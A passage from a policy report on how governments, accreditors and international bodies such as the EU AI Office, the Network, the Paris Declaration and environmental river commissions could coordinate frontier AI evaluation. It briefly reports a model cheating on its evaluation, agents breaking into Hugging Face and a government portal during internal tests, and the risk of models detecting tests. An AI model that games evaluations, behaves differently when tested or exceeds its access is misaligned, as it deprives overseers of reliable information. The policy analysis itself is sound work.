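| Inspection | National authorities, which foreign teams visit | None |
| Agreement | Binding on members since 1981 | None |

For other products, national accreditation bodies have long had agreements, through ILAC and IAF, to recognise one another's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Internet Conference's report, counts membership of these agreements when it grades countries on cross-border cooperation. But a country can belong to both without having a laboratory that can test a frontier model.

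Scale AI tried a more direct approach in early 2025, when it became the first outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company promised that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes in other countries. The offer was voluntary on both sides, so no institute had to accept the results.

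### What the EU requires of developers

The EU has gone furthest in making evaluation a legal duty. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date protocols and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the threshold in Trager's plan.

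The Act doesn't specify what makes an evaluation good enough. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, pointed out that no standards for this existed, and proposed four criteria:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself, and doesn't come from a broken parser or too few questions.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what happens outside the test.
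- Reproducibility means that somebody with the same data, code and settings gets a consistent result.
- Portability means that another institution can run the test on its own computers without much trouble.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook the Commission published in July 2025, now asks developers for the first three. Signing it is one way for developers to show they comply with the Act. External validity is the hardest to achieve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test.

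According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, and to give those evaluators adequate access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip this step if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Developers could use the second exception as an excuse while evaluators are scarce and nobody has defined "qualified". In June 2026 the European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications to require.

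A harmonised standard would give developers more legal certainty. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The bodies have concentrated on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring staff, and missed their original 2025 deadline. The original request didn't cover general-purpose models, so their developers have had to rely on the Code.

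### The Commission's new powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The detailed rules for evaluations came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

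The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission strong powers of access to AI models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for all the access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing, so that the developer can't learn the test questions. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if there is already evidence of a breach.

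The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it has to consider shared owners, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission has to weigh independence against experience, because the people with the most practice at testing frontier models usually got it by working with the developers.

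### Would a foreign evaluation count?

The AI Act doesn't say where an evaluation has to take place. An American developer can test a model in Texas, hire a British evaluator and send both sets of results to the AI Office. Since most frontier developers are outside the EU, the office will often read foreign evaluations.

But it has no duty to accept them, whereas a German regulator must accept the Indian fish study. Suppose UK AISI tests a model's hacking skills and the developer submits the report. The AI Office would want to know which model version and harness the testers used, and whether the safeguards were on. If UK AISI kept the tasks secret for security reasons, the office couldn't repeat the test. Both bodies belong to the Network, so they could solve this by sharing logs in confidence.

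METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to use as proof of compliance, because OpenAI had to approve it before publication and METR didn't consider any of its three time horizon estimates robust. The AI Office could still learn a good deal from the report's account of Sol's cheating.

Tests of finished products fit less well. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. If Singapore tested the hospital's product in a copy of a real ward, the result might be exactly what Ghana needs, but the AI Office would learn less from it about the underlying model.

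AI test results are also harder to reuse than chemical test results. A pesticide is the same substance in every country and every year, so a fish study from 1995 can still be useful, but a developer can update an AI model at any time and keep the name. Any agreement to accept AI results would therefore have to tie each result to an exact version of the model and let the result expire when the developer makes a significant change.

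Countries can use each other's test results without waiting for such an agreement. Ghana could announce that it will treat reports from certain institutes as evidence, provided they include the test settings and the uncertainty in the results. This would give it evidence with almost no expense or effort. An agreement would add a right to the full report and a way to complain if the work was poor.

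### Who could be accredited

Few outside groups evaluate large-scale AI risks. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (September 2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues listed six known evaluators, including RAND, Scale AI and the group that became METR, and warned that the field had too little variety and independence. In 2026, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* still described "a handful of small third-party groups", most of them non-profits.

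It isn't clear who should pay evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. An evaluator that charges developers depends on its customers' goodwill. One that relies on donations stays small, and its donors may have their own views about AI. Governments could charge developers a fee and choose the evaluator themselves, so that the evaluator wouldn't lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

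Accreditors could borrow much of their checklist from Good Laboratory Practice. An evaluator would name a person responsible for each study, keep the logs and have somebody outside the team check the work. An inspector could then trace a published score back to the transcripts. Comparison tests like those for rainwater laboratories would show whether the evaluator measures accurately. So far, no government has set up such a scheme, and neither has the industry's planned standards authority.

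### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, before anyone had agreed on the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the private negotiations went differently. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened. A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

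Both companies reject part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but readers may need the details a company most wants to protect in order to judge the risk.

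The companies also discussed having their own staff watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The first measure is the opposite of the Commission's rule on logging. The second would worsen the shortage of evaluators, since six companies would need six separate teams. It would also make results harder to compare, because no team could test two companies' models side by side.

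Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In an open letter, evaluators demand independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how such pressure can work without censorship. The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and that OpenAI redacted non-public information. The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about discouraging companies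 from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they wrote the report.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was the way they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this and says it is completing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, evaluators depend on staff to tell them what to examine, so the evaluators' contracts should state what employees may tell them.

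### State registries and audits

In the United States, California has opted for a registry of AI auditors and Illinois will require audits by law, steps the federal government hasn't taken.

A registry makes it easier to find out who audits AI companies and to complain about bad work, but it isn't the same as accreditation. Unless California checks applicants' competence before listing them, a foreign regulator will learn little from an auditor's presence on the list.

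The Illinois requirement should give evaluators steadier work, because a developer can't stop inviting auditors when it dislikes a report. But the requirement won't make evaluators independent if the developer can still choose and pay a more agreeable firm the next year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest.

An audit may also involve no new tests. Auditors often check whether a company followed its own procedures, and a company with a weak safety plan can pass that check. For the AI Office or Ghana's health ministry to use an Illinois audit, the report would have to state which model version the auditor examined, what the auditor tested directly, and which claims came from the developer.

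## What a coordinating body does and what makes it work

A coordinating body keeps the common evaluation method up to date, stores the reports and asks questions when two reports conflict. An Illinois audit or a British test is useful to Ghana only if somebody does this work. The body may be a secretariat, a commission or a loose network. It may have no power over its members, and most such bodies, including some with excellent reputations, have very little.

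AI bodies are too new to have much of a record, but environmental bodies have operated for decades, with widely differing results. Four are worth comparing: the commissions for the Rhine, the Danube and the Mekong, and the arrangements of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) against haze, the smoke from forest and peat fires.

### Four environmental bodies

| | Rhine | Danube | Mekong | ASEAN haze agreement |
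|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1950 | Treaty of 1994, in force 1998 | 1995 | Treaty of 2002, in force 2003 |
| Mandate | Water quality, wildlife, floods | Water quality, wildlife, floods, accidents | Development and protection of the lower river | Preventing and fighting fires whose smoke crosses borders |
| Members | Switzerland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the EU | 14 countries and the EU | Cambodia, Laos, Thailand, Vietnam | The ten countries that made up ASEAN at the time |
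| Funding | Members | Members, with EU and donor money for large projects | Members and foreign donors | A voluntary fund |
| Decision rule | Unanimity | Consensus, with a four-fifths majority as a fallback | Unanimity | Consensus |
| Data | National reports and shared monitoring stations | Shared monitoring network and joint surveys | Members' data, plus what China agrees to supply | Satellite images of fires; governments keep the land maps |
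| Results | Much cleaner water, salmon partly restored | Less pollution, many goals unmet | Useful science, little influence over dams | Repeated severe haze |

The Rhine and Mekong countries have nearly identical decision rules, and both require unanimity. The Rhine countries cleaned up their river under that rule, while the Mekong countries deadlocked. Unanimity alone therefore does not explain a body's weakness, although governments that complain about weakness often blame it.

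Five countries set up the Rhine commission in 1950 at the urging of the Dutch, who live at the end of the river and drink from it. For two decades it did little except measure pollution while the river got worse, and by the early 1970s parts of the river had almost no oxygen in summer. New sewage works then brought some improvement. After the Sandoz fire of 1986, the ministers adopted the Rhine Action Programme, which aimed to halve discharges of the worst pollutants between 1985 and 1995 and to bring back the salmon by 2000.

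The programme was a political promise with no legal force. The commission's decisions on what countries should do are still only recommendations, which each government carries out under its own law. The countries nevertheless met the first target for most of the pollutants. Salmon breed again in some tributaries, but they still depend on hatcheries, and several dams stand between them and Basel.

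The Danube commission has a harder job, since its members range from Germany to Moldova and some of them were at war when the others signed the treaty. The members have run a common network of monitoring stations since 1996. About every six years, an international team also travels down the river taking samples with one set of methods, to check each country's own figures. Nitrogen and phosphorus pollution has fallen considerably since the late 1980s, and the oxygen-starved zone where the river enters the Black Sea has shrunk. Much of this is because communist agriculture collapsed and farmers could no longer afford fertiliser, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

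### China and the Mekong

The Mekong River Commission covers only the lower part of the river. China and Myanmar, the two upstream countries, are "dialogue partners", which means they attend some meetings but have no obligations to the commission.

China has built about a dozen large dams on its stretch of the Mekong, which it calls the Lancang. Around a sixth of the river's annual flow comes from China, and the share is much higher in the dry season, when farmers and fish need the water most. In 2002 China agreed to share water-level and rainfall data from two stations, but only during the flood season. In October 2020 it extended this to the whole year. It still doesn't routinely tell its neighbours how much water its reservoirs hold or when it plans to release it, and data from two stations, though enough to warn of a flood, is a poor basis for planning a rice harvest.

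In 2016 China also launched its own forum, Lancang-Mekong Cooperation, which includes all six countries on the river and comes with Chinese funding. Cambodia or Laos can therefore discuss the river with China without going through the commission.

The commission has also had trouble with its own members. A member that wants to dam the main river has to consult the others, normally for six months, but they cannot veto the dam. Laos began this procedure for the Xayaburi dam in 2010. Vietnam and Cambodia wanted more study, the four governments never agreed, and Laos started construction in 2012 anyway. The dam went into full operation in 2019, and Thailand, another member, buys most of its electricity.

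### Indonesia and the haze

In 1997 and 1998, smoke from fires in Indonesia spread over Singapore, Malaysia and beyond for months. Companies and farmers often burn land because burning is the cheapest way to clear it, and drained peat can smoulder for weeks. ASEAN's members signed a treaty in 2002, and it came into force the next year, once six of them had ratified it. Indonesia, where most of the worst fires burn, was not among the six, and its parliament did not ratify the treaty until September 2014.

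The treaty requires each country to prevent and control such fires. It lets neighbours send firefighters only with the consent of the country that has the fire, and it leaves disputes to negotiation. The treaty also provided for a coordinating centre to collect information and organise help, but governments didn't conclude the agreement to establish it until 2023, and the ASEAN secretariat had to fill in until then. ASEAN had promised a region free of haze by 2020, but the fires of 2019 were among the worst in years.

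### Testing the usual explanations

People usually explain Europe's better results by wealth and law, but wealth was not enough, and law worked better with a court behind it. The Rhine countries could afford sewage works, but they were already rich in the 1960s, when the river was filthy. The EU can take a member to court for failing to build sewage works. Indonesia had a legal duty under the haze treaty but no such court behind it, and the fires of 2015, the first year the duty applied, were a disaster. Several Danube countries also cleaned up because they wanted to join the EU, an incentive no river commission could have offered. The poorer Danube countries show that a body can include members with little money if somebody helps them pay.

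Another explanation is that the upstream countries belong to the European commissions. Switzerland is in the Rhine commission even though it isn't in the EU, while China hasn't joined the Mekong's. Membership matters because a commission can't consult or criticise a country that has promised it nothing. It didn't stop Laos or the fires in Indonesia, but it gives the downstream countries a place to object.

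Independent data help in a similar way. Downstream stations on the Rhine can catch polluters who don't report themselves. On the Mekong, researchers outside the commission have partly made up for the data China doesn't share by using satellites to estimate the level of its reservoirs. In January 2021 they noticed the water falling before China told its neighbours, several days into the drop, that it was reducing the flow from its Jinghong dam. China had extended its data-sharing a few months earlier, after a public argument over whether its dams had worsened the drought of 2019. Outside measurement may have put some pressure on China to share more, but China still controlled the flow.

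Satellites detect the fires behind the haze within hours, but these measurements don't show who controls the land. Indonesia and Malaysia have resisted sharing the maps that show which company holds which plot. Singapore passed a law in 2014 that makes companies liable for smoke even if the fire was abroad, but it has struggled to use the law because it lacks that evidence.

The last explanation is that cooperation fails when the country that has to pay isn't the one that benefits. Suppose a dam is worth 10 to the upstream country and costs the downstream country 15. The upstream country will build it, although the two would together be 5 better off without it. If the downstream country pays 12 to stop the dam, the upstream country has 12 instead of 10, and the downstream country loses 12 instead of 15. Any payment between 10 and 15 leaves both better off.

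The Rhine countries tried this with salt. State-owned potash mines in Alsace dumped huge quantities of it into the river, which harmed Dutch waterworks and growers. Under a 1976 treaty, the Netherlands agreed to pay 34% of the cost of reducing the discharges, more than France, which agreed to pay 30% even though its mines were the polluters. Germany agreed to pay another 30% and Switzerland 6%. Even then, people in Alsace objected to the plan for storing the salt underground, the French parliament held up ratification, and the treaty came into force only in 1985. The mines closed in the early 2000s because the potash was running out. The non-binding programme of 1987 did better than this binding treaty with money attached, partly because the Sandoz fire had frightened every country on the river, including the ones upstream.

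Companies and landholders in Indonesia gained from the fires that cause the haze, and often so did local politicians close to them, while other Indonesians breathed the thickest smoke. The World Bank estimated that the 2015 fires cost Indonesia alone about $16 billion, so it is misleading to treat the country as a single party that gains from them. The government's most serious reforms, including an agency to restore drained peat, followed that disaster and not the ratification.

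Four cases are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much. The Rhine had all the advantages at once after 1986, and the Mekong has few of them. The cases do count against the popular beliefs that a body needs majority voting and that a binding treaty determines whether it succeeds. They best support the view that a body works when the upstream countries are members and have some reason to change what they do, whether it is a court, a payment or fear for their own citizens.

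### How the Network came about

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing frontier AI has to such a commission. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network's member institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become separate members, and Kenya joined.

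NIST counts "ten countries" in the Network, but the members are nine countries and the European Union. Under the headings used for the environmental bodies, it looks like this:

| | The Network at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Improving how governments measure and evaluate advanced AI |
| Members | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US |
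| Funding | Members pay for their own work; no compulsory contributions |
| Decision rule | Informal agreement |
| Data rights | None over developers or over its own members |
| Results | A list of agreed practices, a guide to simple automated tests and three joint exercises |

The Network is not based on a treaty, and it can't compel a developer to hand over a model or require a member to run a test or publish the result. The EU AI Office's power to demand access comes from EU law and doesn't extend to its partners in the Network. For example, if the Commission examined a model's weights, the Kenyan institute would not gain the right to see them.

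In December 2025 the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents this as a new focus on the science of measurement. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in February 2025, and the American one had removed the word that June. The narrower purpose makes it easier for governments that disagree about the dangers of AI to stay in the Network. It also means that no member has formally agreed to act on a bad test result.

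Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. AISI said the job for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into more detailed guidance, which they published in July. But a coordinator without its own secretariat depends on one government's staff and budget. The Rhine and Danube commissions have permanent offices that would survive a change of government in any member.

### Two accounts of what the Network is for

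The British and American governments describe the same body differently. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology stresses shared scientific understanding and "internationally recognised approaches", and links them to public trust. It expects that trust to increase the use of AI and create jobs and business opportunities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain's new role was "to make trust the foundation of progress". He also wanted Britain to "lead from the front", so the British account includes some national ambition.

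The American government takes part in the Network to promote its own values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there while supporting sound measurement.

For now the two accounts can coexist, because both governments want better tests and neither has to give up anything. They would conflict if an American model scored worse than a foreign one under a common method, or if somebody proposed inviting China. A body meant to build internationally recognised methods would have good reasons to want Chinese testers, while one meant to counter authoritarian influence would have an obvious reason to exclude them.

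### Who is upstream in AI

Most of the leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so what those two countries do affects nearly every other country, much as an upstream country's actions affect those downstream. Of the two, only the United States belongs to the Network.

China's absence from the Network harms testing less than its absence from the Mekong commission harms water planning. Many of the best Chinese models have public weights, so any institute with enough computers can test them without the Chinese government's permission. But the Network's members learn nothing from China about unreleased models, tests that Chinese institutes have run, or accidents in Chinese laboratories, and they can't agree with China on a protocol.

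The United States is a member, but the cases of Laos and Indonesia suggest that membership guarantees little. Its testing is voluntary, and the other members have no court to turn to and little to offer in payment. They can use access to their markets as leverage, as the EU does, but few of those markets are large enough for a developer to fear losing.

Britain's position is especially delicate because it coordinates the Network while relying on American companies' permission to test their models before release. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said in September that this special access was partly why his government would want to stay "in lock step with the United States", according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He was urging Britain to sign the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a Finnish-led declaration calling for human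 control of AI and compulsory testing before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but Britain, the United States and China had not signed.

This gives an American company some leverage over the Network's coordinator that no French mine ever had over the Rhine commission's office. If Britain pressed for compulsory testing and developers responded by withdrawing access, the Network's most experienced tester would lose its best source of information. Jones thought Britain could sign anyway and then broker an agreement with Washington. That may be realistic, since the companies also benefit from British tests, but his argument shows how much the coordinator has to weigh before criticising anyone.

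Data are a problem for the same reason. No member has the equivalent of a riverbank monitoring station for the systems that developers run inside their own companies. A downstream regulator can usefully test what reaches the public, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal were in internal tests at the time.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting of about fifty political leaders, company executives, researchers and others, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI and the US Treasury Secretary. According to the French presidency, the meeting's closing declaration was the first in which companies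 joined governments in promising a coordinated response to the risks of the most advanced models.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has three main parts. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with the models. The priorities are misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the models.

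In the second part, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. The third part covers sharing warnings.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | To establish one, building on existing frameworks | Who writes it and who approves it |
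| Publication | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive, and who hosts and pays for the repository |
| Independent evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Which models, how much access, and who picks the evaluator |
| Shutdown | Developers implement fail-safe mechanisms | Who can order a shutdown |
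| Incidents | To see value in common categories and timely sharing, and in exploring a new mechanism | Whether anyone has to report |
| Harm across borders | Policymakers recognise that laws need to make responsibilities clear | What the laws should provide |
| Whistleblowers | Policymakers offer secure, confidential channels | Where a foreign employee should go |

None of these commitments has a deadline or a penalty. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. The declaration stresses "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" but sets no dates.

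The wording on independent evaluation is especially loose. Developers are to support it in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which would let a company keep a contract that gives it approval over the evaluator's report. Developers also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment could mean a good deal in the EU, but it requires nothing in a country whose authorities have not established or recognised any such standard.

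The commitment on publication is the most promising part, because it is concrete and would take few resources. The repository could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. But the declaration doesn't specify which details must be reported, such as the evaluation harness and settings. A standard form without them would make results look comparable when they aren't.

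The signatories recognise that the Network and other existing networks "can play" a role in making methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. That wording gives the Network no task, money or authority. It does point governments towards a body that already has a guide and some experience of joint tests, and using that body is better than starting another.

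### Who signed in Paris

Even official lists of the signatories differ. Canada's was the first to circulate. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that it has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research or campaign groups.

The latest official list, which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, has nine countries. The extra three are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The list also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list includes all nine and the Japanese company Sakana AI.

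The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong about Japan. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan did not join, and that the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, explained on 10 November that it didn't want to prejudge any particular approach. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the meeting that there could be various ways to oversee frontier AI. The nine countries on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, so somebody may have copied the list of participants. UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), which describes the same meeting, mentions no signature. It is therefore safe to count only the six countries on both lists, and British and Sierra Leonean support remains unconfirmed. The declaration is open to new signatories, so the number may grow.

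The main absentees were the United States, China, Google and Meta, according to BetaKit. No Chinese developer is on either list. The European Union had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, even though its AI Office has legal powers.

The declaration relies on the Network, but most members haven't endorsed it. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada and France are among the six countries confirmed to have signed. Even if Britain has signed, seven members have not. The Network's largest member has also resisted a similar plan.

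France spent September and October trying to get the G7, the seven rich democracies it chairs in 2026, to create a high-level group for testing advanced models and sharing information about incidents. The digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States wouldn't join the other six in a common statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe, quotes no named American official, but cites an anonymous one who called the French plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. France planned to try again in December.

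The American complaint about vagueness has some merit, since the Paris text that followed is also vague, but the United States could have proposed something more precise. Because the American government has not joined, the declaration's practical value depends mainly on Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are free to publish their results in a standard format regardless of the government's position.

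Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027 and wants to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI there. The G20 includes both China and the United States, while neither the Network nor the G7 does. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of UK AISI, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. As a coordinator, Britain should build those standards on the Network's guide. Otherwise, evaluators will have another document to reconcile with the American draft, the ISO proposal and the Paris framework.

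### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations is the only forum where every government has a seat. The General Assembly resolution that created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss how to respond to the panel's evidence. Like the panel, the Dialogue covers only non-military AI.

The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, each alongside an existing UN meeting. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, lead the discussions and summarise them. After the second meeting, they are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy.

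The Dialogue therefore has near-universal membership, but it runs no tests, holds no data on models and can't bind anyone. It wasn't designed to do these things. Ghana can use the Dialogue to say that it lacks access to test results and to find allies among the many countries in the same position. Ghana can't do this through the Network because it isn't a member.

American hostility limits what the Dialogue can achieve. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control over AI. While that remains the policy, countries are unlikely to agree at a UN meeting on evaluation rules that bind American developers. They might still reach a modest agreement, for example on what a government should receive when a company sells it a model for use in hospitals.

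### China's proposed organisation

China has proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested that city as the headquarters. President Xi promoted it that November at the APEC summit in South Korea. The government presents it as a way to coordinate rules and standards and to help developing countries get access to AI, so that the technology doesn't become, in Li's words, an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

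At the end of 2025 the organisation was still a proposal. China had named a city and a set of aims, but had not published a founding agreement covering members' contributions, voting or rights to data. The four environmental bodies can be compared on these three points. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the organisation would test models, write standards or mainly finance projects.

Developing countries have reasons to be interested. An organisation that provided training and equipment might help Ghana's testers more than a place at a technical workshop in San Diego. But the country that proposes, hosts and funds a body usually has considerable influence over it. Lancang-Mekong Cooperation gave the downstream countries money and a place in the discussions, while China kept control of its dams. A government considering the new organisation should ask whether its testers could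 examine an unreleased Chinese model and publish what they found.

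## Proposals for a stronger international evaluation body

The proposals for a stronger international body differ widely on which unreleased models its testers could examine, something a government would want to know before joining China's organisation or any other. Several proposals borrow from older international agreements, though the environmental agreements fit AI only in part.

### Where the environmental comparison fails

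Norway can measure British sulphur from a monitoring station on its own soil without asking Britain. A regulator can do something similar with a model whose weights are public. To test an unreleased model, or a closed one without its filters, the regulator needs the developer's consent or a legal power like the EU's. It therefore lacks the independent check that made emission reports believable, and outside measurements won't reveal whether a developer has misreported what an internal model can do.

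AI also changes much faster than rivers do. The EU took eight years to settle its first boundaries for river quality. A developer that releases a new flagship model every six months would release 16 in that time. Rules for recording and comparing results could last eight years, but particular tasks and thresholds would go out of date sooner, so an AI body has to be able to replace them without renegotiating a treaty.

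An AI evaluation body would have to keep some tests secret, because publishing a test can spoil it or spread dangerous knowledge. EMEP never needed such secrecy, since publishing a sulphate reading doesn't affect next year's rain. This secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to catch the AI body's mistakes.

Emissions testing offers a precedent for AI models that detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. AI testers could similarly compare their results with records of a model's behaviour in ordinary use, but the developer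 usually holds those records.

Another difference is that sulphur was an unwanted by-product, so a power station could fit a filter and go on selling electricity. A dangerous AI capability is often part of what customers pay for, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them as well as to attackers. Limiting it therefore reduces the developer's sales, and governments that use the model for their own defence may not want the limit either.

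The small number of developers makes AI easier to supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies. It also reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. A few dozen inspectors could get to know all the main AI developers.

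This advantage may not last. Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power, and he accepts that his plans would make less sense if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training over many sites. Having so few companies also gives each one more bargaining power, because a regulator that loses one developer's cooperation may lose access to information about a fifth of the frontier.

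### A consortium of evaluators and developers

In 2023 Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and third-party evaluators. It would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to accredited evaluators and use the results to produce standards.

The proposed consortium was meant to fix a badly organised market for AI evaluation. The evaluators working with leading developers seemed to concentrate on extreme risks, such as weapons, and neglect others, such as disruption of financial systems or supply chains. They also had trouble sharing what they learned. If four groups were testing chemistry and none was testing finance, a consortium could notice the gap and move one of them to finance.

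It could also simplify the contacts between organisations. Suppose that 6 developers, 6 evaluators and 10 regulators each have to deal with every organisation in the other two groups:

6 × 6 + 6 × 10 + 6 × 10 = 156 relationships

If each relationship needs its own contract and confidentiality terms, the legal work may take longer than the testing. With a consortium as intermediary, only 22 relationships would be needed. However, a mistake by the consortium would affect all 22, and a standard contract would bring some of the same benefit without a new organisation.

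After a bad result, the consortium would help its members respond together. Several developers have promised in their policies to strengthen safeguards or pause once a model reaches a certain capability. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival whose model is about to reach the same point. The consortium could warn the rival and arrange for both to take the same precautions. This would ease the prisoner's dilemma, but only among members. Competitors who jointly hold back products could also face legal challenges under competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval first.

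It is hard to keep evaluators independent when the companies they test belong to the organisation that assigns them, a problem Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognised. Researchers at Google DeepMind had suggested that developers should do most capability testing themselves and leave outsiders to evaluate the wider effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted outside evaluators for both, and for risks that arise from how people use a model. They remarked that the DeepMind researchers' proposal could look like an attempt to spare the laboratories responsibility.

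They recommended modest next steps: consulting the people affected, doing more research, holding workshops, writing a final proposal and raising money. Much of what they wanted to connect has since developed separately. Government institutes meet in the Network, and the largest companies have their own association, but outside evaluators still negotiate with each developer individually.

### An agency with inspectors

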